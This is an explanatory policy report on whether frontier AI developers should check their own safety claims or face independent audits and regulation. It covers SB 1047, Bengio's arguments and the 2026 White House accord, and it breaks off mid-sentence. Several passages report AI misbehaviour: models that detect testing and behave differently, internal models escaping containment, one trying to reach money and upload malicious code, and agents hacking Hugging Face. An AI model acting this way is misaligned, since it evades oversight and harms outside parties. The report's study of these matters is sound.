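# Self-regulation versus independent oversight of AI developers

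## Who checks an AI developer's safety claims today

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI models that write software, plan laboratory work and find security holes in computer systems. Some of these abilities could help a person do great harm, so the companies test new models before release and usually publish the results. People in AI policy disagree about how far anyone should rely on those reports. Under self-regulation, companies, alone or through an industry body, set their own safety rules and judge whether they have met them. Under independent oversight, the checkers are private or public bodies that the company does not own or control and that do not depend on it for income. In August 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defended a California bill called SB 1047, writing that corporations should not be left to "grade their own homework".

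The companies in question are frontier developers, which build AI systems at or near the best available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under that definition, a developer that stops improving its models will fairly soon no longer count as a frontier developer.

### Between training and release

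When training ends, the developer knows the new model's abilities only roughly, so its staff test for dangerous ones. They sometimes use a version that answers any request, however harmful, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Then they add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft. They test again to find out how much risk remains. Some of these tests are red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get round the protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this sequence as the common one. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, and a released model normally comes with a system card, a document on its properties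 and risks.

In practice the steps overlap. Developers also test models during training and after release, and they may use a model inside the company (internal deployment) before the public knows it exists.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Many of the promises in these frameworks are conditional. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, control access and monitor use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve published frameworks. All twelve provide for safeguards on released models. Nine define thresholds of dangerous ability,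 nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

AI developers' safety frameworks measure risk differently. Microsoft uses written descriptions to rate an ability as low, medium, high or critical risk, while xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores. Two companies could therefore get the same test result, treat it differently, and both fully comply with their own policies.

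Some developers also write risk reports, in which they assess the dangers of their own models and how well their safeguards work. Unlike a system card, which describes one release, a risk report commits the company to a view of how much danger there is. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on what these reports contain, what the company may redact before publication, and when outsiders review them. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

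### The four jobs inside "grading"

Bengio's word "grading" covers four jobs, which different people could do. The first is to run the tests by giving the model tasks and recording how it does. The second is to set the pass mark, which means deciding how much dangerous ability is too much without protection and how much protection is enough. The third is to decide whether the model passed, which often takes judgment because a test may not bring out everything the model can do and the evidence may be mixed. The fourth is to act on a failure by delaying the release, restricting it, adding safeguards or calling it off.

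A company can hand over one of these jobs and keep the other three. A developer that announces "external testing" has usually handed over part of the first. Medicine divides the jobs differently. American drug companies run their own clinical trials, but under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) established, as *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out. The agency then judges the results and decides whether the drug may be sold. Knowing that a company runs its own tests is therefore of little use without knowing who does the other jobs.

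### One model, four arrangements

In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release a model called Astra, whose skill at cyberattacks had risen sharply. The table shows how the four jobs are handled for such a model under four arrangements. OpenAI and other developers already use the first two, and the last two are proposals.

| Arrangement | Runs the tests | Sets the pass mark | Judges the result | Acts on a failure |
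|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company does everything | Company staff | The company, in its safety framework | The company's safety group and leadership | The company |
| An outside evaluator tests | The evaluator, alongside company staff | The company | The company, with the evaluator's findings in hand | The company |
| A licensed auditor judges | The auditor, or others under its supervision | Whoever writes the standard that the auditor applies | The auditor | The auditor withholds its certificate; the company decides what to do, unless a law makes the certificate a condition of release |
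| A regulator can block release | The company at first, later independent testers | The regulator, or the law behind it | The regulator | The regulator |

**The company sets the rules, tests the model and judges the result.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model is High if it could significantly increase existing dangers of severe harm, and Critical if it could open a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. This was a judgement about uncertain evidence, and a company more eager to release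 the model might have decided differently.

The company also decides what happens next. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. For Astra, OpenAI worked on stronger monitoring and containment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to open the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In OpenAI's favor, it disclosed an awkward finding the day after reaching it, and it had a decent reason to revise its rules, since another of its unreleased models had just broken into the systems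 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But it was changing the threshold while one of its models was close to it.

New laws still let developers set their own risk thresholds. California's SB 53, in the text METR reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds it uses, but leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise has signatories define their own risk tiers, though it requires the tiers to be measurable.

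**An outside evaluator runs the tests.** For GPT-5, an earlier model, OpenAI brought in outside organisations to test offensive cyber skills, among other things. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers in cybersecurity and biosafety worked on versions with and without safeguards, and their results supplemented the tests OpenAI ran under its own framework. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but OpenAI reviews and approves what the assessors publish. OpenAI still set the pass mark, judged the results and made the final decision.

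Outsiders came somewhat closer to judging a developer's safety claims with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Few organisations outside the big developers could test how dangerous the model might become if a malicious user retrained it, so OpenAI ran the test itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. That is more than most companies do, but the reviewers were still only advisers. A few evaluators have since worked inside developers, where they can see more because they have access to internal systems and staff, but the company still makes the decision.

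An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a private body licensed by a government to certify AI developers or their systems. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), it would review the evidence, conduct or supervise tests, and determine whether a system meets requirements set in advance. The paper proposes that each finding apply to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer or a family of models in general. For Astra, an IVO might certify the restricted service through which approved security teams use the model, but not Astra in general.

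Brundage and colleagues want much broader audits that examine the company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The Hugging Face breach supports their view, because the model responsible was unreleased and so there was no public service to certify. A narrower certificate has the advantage that everyone can tell what it covers.

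**A regulator can block release.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a version of this called release gate regulation. Companies would first share their own test results with the regulator. Over time, independent bodies such as the AI safety institutes set up by several governments would also run tests, and the regulator could then decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the evidence on Astra fell short, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before anyone outside the company used the model. The proposal also allows for tests during training, which checks made only at release would not cover.

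Some government bodies test AI models today but cannot require developers to take part. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

### First-, second- and third-party checking

Auditors classify checks by the checker's relation to the company, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies this older classification to AI. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract does the checking or hires someone to do it, as when a police department tests a face recognition system before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the checking, normally against a standard fixed beforehand. An audit in this sense goes beyond testing by comparing a company's claims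 and practices with a stated standard. For frontier developers, it has to draw on information that is not public.

The label "third-party" becomes unclear when a company hires its own checker. The American National Standards Institute's guide *1st, 2nd, 3rd Party Audits Explained* counts outside consultants as first-party auditors when they act on the company's behalf and for its purposes, but OpenAI calls its paid assessors third parties. Raji and colleagues note that people might call a hired contractor's audit "third-party" and yet deny that it is "external", because of who pays. They conclude that one should look at the specific arrangements instead of the label. This seems right, because "third-party" alone doesn't specify who chose the checker, who paid, or which of the four jobs the checker did.

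By any of these definitions, outsiders do little of the checking. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, that participation was voluntary, and that each assessment covered a model at a single point in time, though companies kept changing their models. Full frontier auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, but they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier research, says that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

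Laws elsewhere also rely mostly on self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 provisions in places such as Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they let the company choose. The independent checks are concentrated in financial supervision and data protection, where they were already customary, and are less common in rules written for AI.

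### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House internal and external testing of their models before release. That September Anthropic became the first to publish a safety framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. In Europe, most large developers committed in summer 2025 to signing the Code of Practice, but xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Week in AI Governance*. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already had agreements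 with Anthropic and OpenAI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, and officials finished it by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* had noted in February that the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act were due to begin on 2 August. On 4 August the White House met the leading developers about the American framework but kept its text private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September leaders of six companies signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes,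 though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

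## Bengio's argument that companies cannot grade their own homework

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. His article on SB 1047, Bengio (2024), *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, appeared in Fortune on 15 August 2024, while the bill was still before the state legislature. He was answering Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had argued that the bill would harm the American AI ecosystem. Fortune notes that the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, facilitated Bengio's article. According to TIME, Li's new company had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm campaigning against the bill. These ties don't affect the logic of the arguments, but they are relevant to Bengio's description of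 the bill as "light touch".

### The argument in five steps

The article is short and leaves some steps unstated. A week earlier Bengio had signed a letter to California's leaders with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and it fills most of the gaps: Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Together the two texts give roughly this argument:

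1. Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and much of that harm would fall on people outside the company.
2. Profit and market share pull companies away from caution.
3. Outsiders cannot check a company's assurances that its models are safe.
4. Society does not take the makers of medicines, aircraft or food at their word.
5. So voluntary promises should become legal duties, which would also stop careful companies from losing to careless ones.

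### Harm, profit and assurances

The claim about catastrophe only has to show that the risk is large enough to guard against. The four professors conceded that nobody knows the exact nature or timing of the danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio has said even a 1% chance of extinction or of the destruction of democracy is unacceptable. That will not persuade people who put the odds near zero, but the argument does not depend on a risk of extinction. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counts as critical harm a biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. In the summer of 2025, several developers reported that their own systems had crossed new thresholds for biological risk,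 as Bengio wrote in TIME's *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*.

A company would have enough reason to be careful if its model could hurt only the company itself, but a catastrophe would also hurt other people, and the company can lose no more than it owns. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* points out that once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

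The claim about profit does not assume that executives are bad people. At a Montreal conference in 2024, Bengio said that without rules, even a business leader with good values loses ground to less scrupulous people (Lowey, 2024, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). Formal models of an AI race produce similar results under some assumptions.

Bengio's own defence of the bill contains an objection to this, though. He argued that the bill would place little extra burden on companies because the leading ones had already promised most of what it required. If they had promised it freely, the pressure to be less cautious can't have been overwhelming. The best answer is probably that a company that promises to hold back a dangerous model gives up nothing until it has such a model and a rival is about to release one. Bengio is predicting what companies will do when caution requires a sacrifice,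 and their behaviour before then is weak evidence either way.

Anyone can use a released model and try to get round its safeguards, so the claim that outsiders cannot check is too strong. But outsiders usually cannot examine models that exist only inside the company, or find out which test results the company left out. Government experts face limits too. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, could not properly test the final version. The public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained.

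A law could give outsiders better access, but it could not make the tests reliable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced models can detect when someone is testing them and then behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chairs, also warns that this is making testing before release harder, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026). A company could therefore publish everything in good faith and still be wrong about its model, and an outside checker who relied on the same tests would be wrong too.

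### Medicines, aircraft and sandwich shops

Bengio appealed to consistency when he compared AI with other industries and asked why it should be an exception. The homework metaphor fits medicine well, because drug companies run their own trials and a regulator evaluates the results.

Bengio had explained this reasoning eight months earlier in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), prepared for a US Senate forum. He wrote that a potentially dangerous AI system, like a new drug, should be considered unsafe until its developer proves otherwise. He expressly did not want the government to have to find the faults. Companies that must prove safety have a strong reason to pay for safety research, but they gain nothing from looking hard for problems if they may proceed until an official finds one.

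Regulating AI is harder than regulating medicine. A drug trial counts how patients with a particular illness fare, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and there is no agreed measure of "sufficiently safe". Developers also keep changing their models, whereas an approved pill stays the same, and a model, unlike a pill, can detect that it is being tested. These difficulties are a poor reason to leave the judgment to the company, which faces them too and has more to gain from a favourable answer. In one respect, the case for outside checks is stronger for AI, because a drug mostly endangers people who chose to take it, while a cyberattack carried out with a model can hit people who have never used it.

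Food authorities set hygiene rules and inspect kitchens, but they don't approve each sandwich. Bengio and colleagues complained that dangerous AI systems face fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers, but rules like those for sandwich shops would let a developer release whatever it liked as long as its procedures passed inspection.

Aerospace is an awkward example, because the same letter cites Boeing as a company that regulators had allowed to regulate itself, with "horrific" results. Bengio wrote a week later that society does not accept self-grading in aerospace, but by the letter's account regulators had not always upheld that principle.

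The comparisons support two quite different kinds of outside check: a regulator who approves each product before sale, or an inspector who looks at how the maker works.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

Bengio argues that voluntary safety promises should become legal duties because companies compete. If a safety test delays a release by a month, a company that runs it alone loses a month to its rivals, but if the law makes every company run it, none falls behind. This argument works only among companies that the law covers. SB 1047 would have covered any large developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, but a foreign company with no business there could have ignored it.

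The argument also depends on the duties being similar for everyone, and on this point the bill was weaker than the metaphor. Bengio acknowledged in the Fortune article that the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks. Under the final text, a developer had to write its own safety protocol before training a large model. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable. The developer made these judgments itself and did not need any agency's permission.

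What the bill mainly added was scrutiny afterwards:

- From 1 January 2026, each developer had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance. An earlier plan would have started the audits in 2028, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.
- The auditor would see unredacted material, assess the company's internal controls, list any breaches and sign the report. The company would publish a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could demand the full one.
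- Developers had to keep records of their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.
- A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and employees who took concerns to the state had legal protection.

Under the bill, the company would still have evaluated its own work, but it would have had to keep the evaluation, sign it and show it to an auditor once a year. The auditor would not have been very independent, because the company would have hired it, an arrangement known as auditee pays, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract depends on the company for income. The audit could also have come months after a release. Still, the bill would have barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything important, and they would have faced fines if they did.

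The Attorney General could also sue developers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalties could reach $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. A court could also order the company to stop. The court could compare a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models to decide whether it had taken reasonable care. This would have somewhat reduced the advantage of being less careful than competitors, since a company far below its rivals would look careless. But if the rivals were all lax, a lax company would look normal.

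Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with who should check developers. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so the public might feel safe while a smaller, specialised model caused harm, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not object to the audits.

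Newsom wanted rules based on a system's actual risks. But somebody must test a model before anyone knows whether such a law covers it, and unless the law names someone else, the developer will do it. Training cost is a cruder measure but easier to verify, although the bill accepted the developer's own reasonable estimate of that too.

### What Bengio has asked for since

In his 2023 Senate statement, Bengio wanted much more than SB 1047 later offered. He wanted developers to need authorisation, the government to be able to stop the development or release of an advanced model, and a regulator to hold an off-switch. In August 2024 he defended the bill as a compromise, calling it a "bare minimum". His later proposals mostly return to the stronger position, and some address dangers that a check at release would miss.

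One of these is internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. In an October 2025 TIME article on the subject, *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Charlotte Stix called for transparency and effective public oversight. SB 1047 had addressed part of this, since its duty to assess a model covered internal use as well as release. Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened Bengio and Stix's case. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, internal models escaped at both companies, and one tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. The damage appears to have been limited.

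Bengio has also long favoured liability, meaning that companies pay for the harm they cause. In October 2023 he and other researchers asked governments to make developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. In 2024 he named transparency and liability as two of SB 1047's main strengths, according to Lowey. He argued that liability makes a company's scientists and lawyers anticipate lawsuits without the government telling them how to build AI. In November 2025 he went further and suggested liability insurance for AI developers, modelled on nuclear power.

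*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) had already worked out such a scheme. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, whether or not it had been careless, and it would have to carry insurance. The insurance would cover damages the company could not otherwise pay. The insurer would also become another grader, because having its own money at stake would give it reason to look closely at the company. But Noema notes that the largest harms would exceed any plausible policy, and Bengio's argument rests on those harms. Liability therefore seems a useful addition to checks made beforehand but a poor replacement for them.

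By 2026 Bengio was again asking for a public agency. That April, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security holes, to a small group of American companies so that they could protect their systems first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports that Bengio called for a body like the Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions. He also wanted an agreement with China, whose leading models he put about six months behind America's. That would extend the same rules to companies that a Californian law could never reach.

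On 13 October 2026, soon after the White House accord, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, published an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They said voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents that would eventually be open to the public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They also wanted new frontier models to have no connection to outside networks at first and to be under independent oversight. These demands apply while a company is still developing and testing a model.

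The letter also described some of the recent incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, but he has also attributed the incidents mainly to engineering failures, so the two sides agree on much of what went wrong. If ordinary good practice would have prevented the breaches, companies could in principle fix the problem themselves. But leading developers had strong reasons to follow it and still failed to, which is roughly what Bengio's argument predicts.

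### Who should do the grading instead

Even if Bengio's argument is sound, it shows only that the company should not be the sole judge. Another judge might do worse. Bengio has at different times called for a national agency, independent third parties, insurers and an international body, but his argument doesn't establish which would be best. Auditors are often paid by the companies they audit, and a government agency may know less about a model than the people who built it.

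An agency may also come to serve the companies it regulates, which is known as regulatory capture. Critics suspected something similar in September 2026, when large developers supported safety rules that could raise costs and keep smaller rivals out, according to DCNews' *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*. Governments can also obstruct outside checks. CNA reports that until two days before the scientists' letter, the Trump administration was blocking American developers from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests.

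Bengio does give a reason to prefer a public body for one of the four jobs involved in "grading", deciding how much risk is acceptable. He wrote in Fortune that a democratic process should settle how much risk is worth taking. In a discussion with 80,000 Hours about when an AI system should refuse a request, he said that society decides how much risk to accept. He similarly complained that, with Mythos, private individuals were deciding the fate of everyone else's infrastructure.

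This reasoning would apply even to a company that was honest, competent and under no pressure from rivals, so it does not depend on the claims about profit or hidden evidence. It supports public control over the pass mark, but it is much less help in deciding who should run the tests or judge the results. Skill, access and honesty matter more for those tasks, and a private auditor might well do them better than a ministry.

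## The case for leaving safety checks to the developers

The usual case for self-regulation is that developers should write their own safety rules and judge their own models, with outsiders advising them and the ordinary law dealing with any harm. President Trump and the leaders of six companies endorsed roughly this view in a White House accord on 29 September 2026. "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", they wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

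The arguments for leaving safety checks to developers come from people who disagree about much else, including some who don't hold that view. Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047 but wants legislation. Yann LeCun thinks fears of human extinction are absurd. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes the dangers seriously and wants an industry-funded body to test models.

### Expertise and the pace of change

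Developers have the computers needed to test their models and the staff who know those models best. These staff know what went into a model's training, where earlier versions failed, and which tests the model may have seen before. An official who arrives a month before release has to learn all this from them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ran the retraining test itself because few outsiders had the computing power. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, expects that even an independent testing body would need most of its funding from industry to attract good people and pay for large-scale tests.

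Part of this gap is a matter of money, though. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the American government's testing unit as a bit player and Britain's as far larger and more powerful, so a government that wants expertise can evidently buy some. And although knowing a model well helps qualify someone to test it, that knowledge is a poor qualification for deciding how much danger other people should accept.

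The argument that lawmakers are too slow is harder to answer. A legislature may take a year to pass a law and longer to amend it, while developers release new models every few months. Sanger reports that the central idea behind the companies' 2023 promises to the Biden White House was that they would monitor themselves because federal rules could not keep up. Hassabis wants tests updated perhaps every quarter, with new ones replacing those that models now pass easily, and no parliament could update them that often.

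This is a strong reason not to write particular tests into a statute. But a law can instead impose a general duty and leave the tests to others. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that can change its own rules quickly can also loosen them when they become inconvenient.

### Customers, investors and courts

A company whose product does harm can expect to lose customers, pay more for insurance and face lawsuits. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that security laws would punish companies for neglect, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports. On this view, the government doesn't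 have to predict what will go wrong, because the company, which knows most about its models, decides how much to spend on prevention and bears the losses if it spends too little.

Some events in the autumn of 2026 fit this account. On the day of the accord, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. That week, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. As far as the public knows, nobody ordered OpenAI to take either step.

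But Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so investors had hardly deserted it. Customers also had little reason to leave, because the victim was another company and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the setup that ChatGPT users get. Customers punish failures that affect them, but outsiders harmed by a failure have to rely on the courts, and safety advocates replied to Sacks that the courts act only after the damage. Acting afterward may be good enough for a data breach, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

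### Li on small firms, universities and open models

Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...* that SB 1047 would hurt those already weakest in AI, namely universities, the public sector and small companies.

- The bill would make a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it. No developer can foresee every use, she wrote, least of all a beginner, so developers would become defensive.
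- It would require a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model that its maker could turn off.
- Universities teach and do research with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They already lack data and computing power, and would suffer most if companies stopped sharing.

She also called the bill's threshold arbitrary, and complained that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes.

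The bill's final text addressed some of these objections. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled, so the requirement did not cover a copy a student had downloaded. They had to take reasonable care against critical harm, which is much less demanding than foreseeing every misuse. The $100 million threshold excluded nearly all small firms. Li granted that academic models fell below it, but she worried that universities might cross it if governments funded them properly.

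Li's point about sharing still holds after these changes. A large company that may have to pay for what strangers do with its free model has a reason to stop giving models away, and a university can't train a replacement. Anyone who favours strict liability has to accept some loss of sharing. Still, Li wrote that she was not "anti-AI governance" and offered to help the bill's author write a better bill. She argues for narrow, careful rules, and her essay gives little support to having none.

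### LeCun on leaky sandboxes

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He called the summer's incidents "totally preventable" in an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents had done what their developers asked, but the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them during tests, "were leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, the fix is ordinary security work, such as cutting the test machines off from the internet and giving the agents fewer permissions. Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

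LeCun's diagnosis of the incidents is plausible, and many people who fear AI far more than he does share it, but it is an odd argument for self-regulation. He also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and self-regulation would leave those labs in charge. Engineers can fix only what their managers let them fix, and Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The comparison with jets doesn't support self-regulation either, since aircraft makers answer to regulators, at least in principle.

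LeCun's interview is better evidence against slowing AI down. If the failures came from bad sandboxes, developers can build better ones without stopping research.

### The lead over China

The Trump administration mainly argues that regulation would make America lose its lead in AI. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that (Fortune, 2026). In June he signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

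This argument is much stronger against a long halt to development than against a short check. Hassabis proposes a review of up to 30 days before release. If China's best models are about six months behind, as Bengio estimated in April 2026, such a review would take up at most a sixth of the lead, and the developer's researchers could keep working during it.

The administration has not kept to this approach consistently either. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models as a de facto licensing system.

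### If-then rules

Developers regulate themselves through safety frameworks, which contain conditional promises, also called if-then rules. To apply a rule, a company needs tests that give warning before a model gains the dangerous ability the rule covers. If the tests show that a model has the ability, or might have it, the company must put the promised safeguards in place before going further.

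Anthropic applied its own safety policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy required stronger protection for any model that could substantially help a person with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had not proved that Opus 4 could do this, but after testing it could not rule it out, so it released the model with tighter security around the weights and with filters meant to block dangerous answers.

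These rules are attractive because people can agree on them without agreeing about the future. Somebody who thinks AI will not help with bioweapons for twenty years can still accept a rule about them, since it requires almost nothing of the company until AI gains that ability. The company can also correct a bad test without waiting for a legislature.

The weakness of an if-then rule is that no outsider can declare that a model has met its condition. Publishing the rule at least lets others notice when the company breaks or rewrites it, and developers have a mixed record of sticking to theirs.

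### Rivals testing each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests, while o3 did well. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more mistakes.

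A rival developer has the skilled staff, computing power and long experience with similar models that other outside testers lack. It also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. Both companies published unflattering findings about themselves, which counts in favour of the method.

But the public could already use these models, so the exchange could not have stopped a bad release. Either company could have declined to take part. Regular partners might also become lenient with each other, since each would know that its own models would be checked next.

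### The White House accord

The accord's full title is *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump signed the accord with Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

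The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company should have four "layers of controls and audits":

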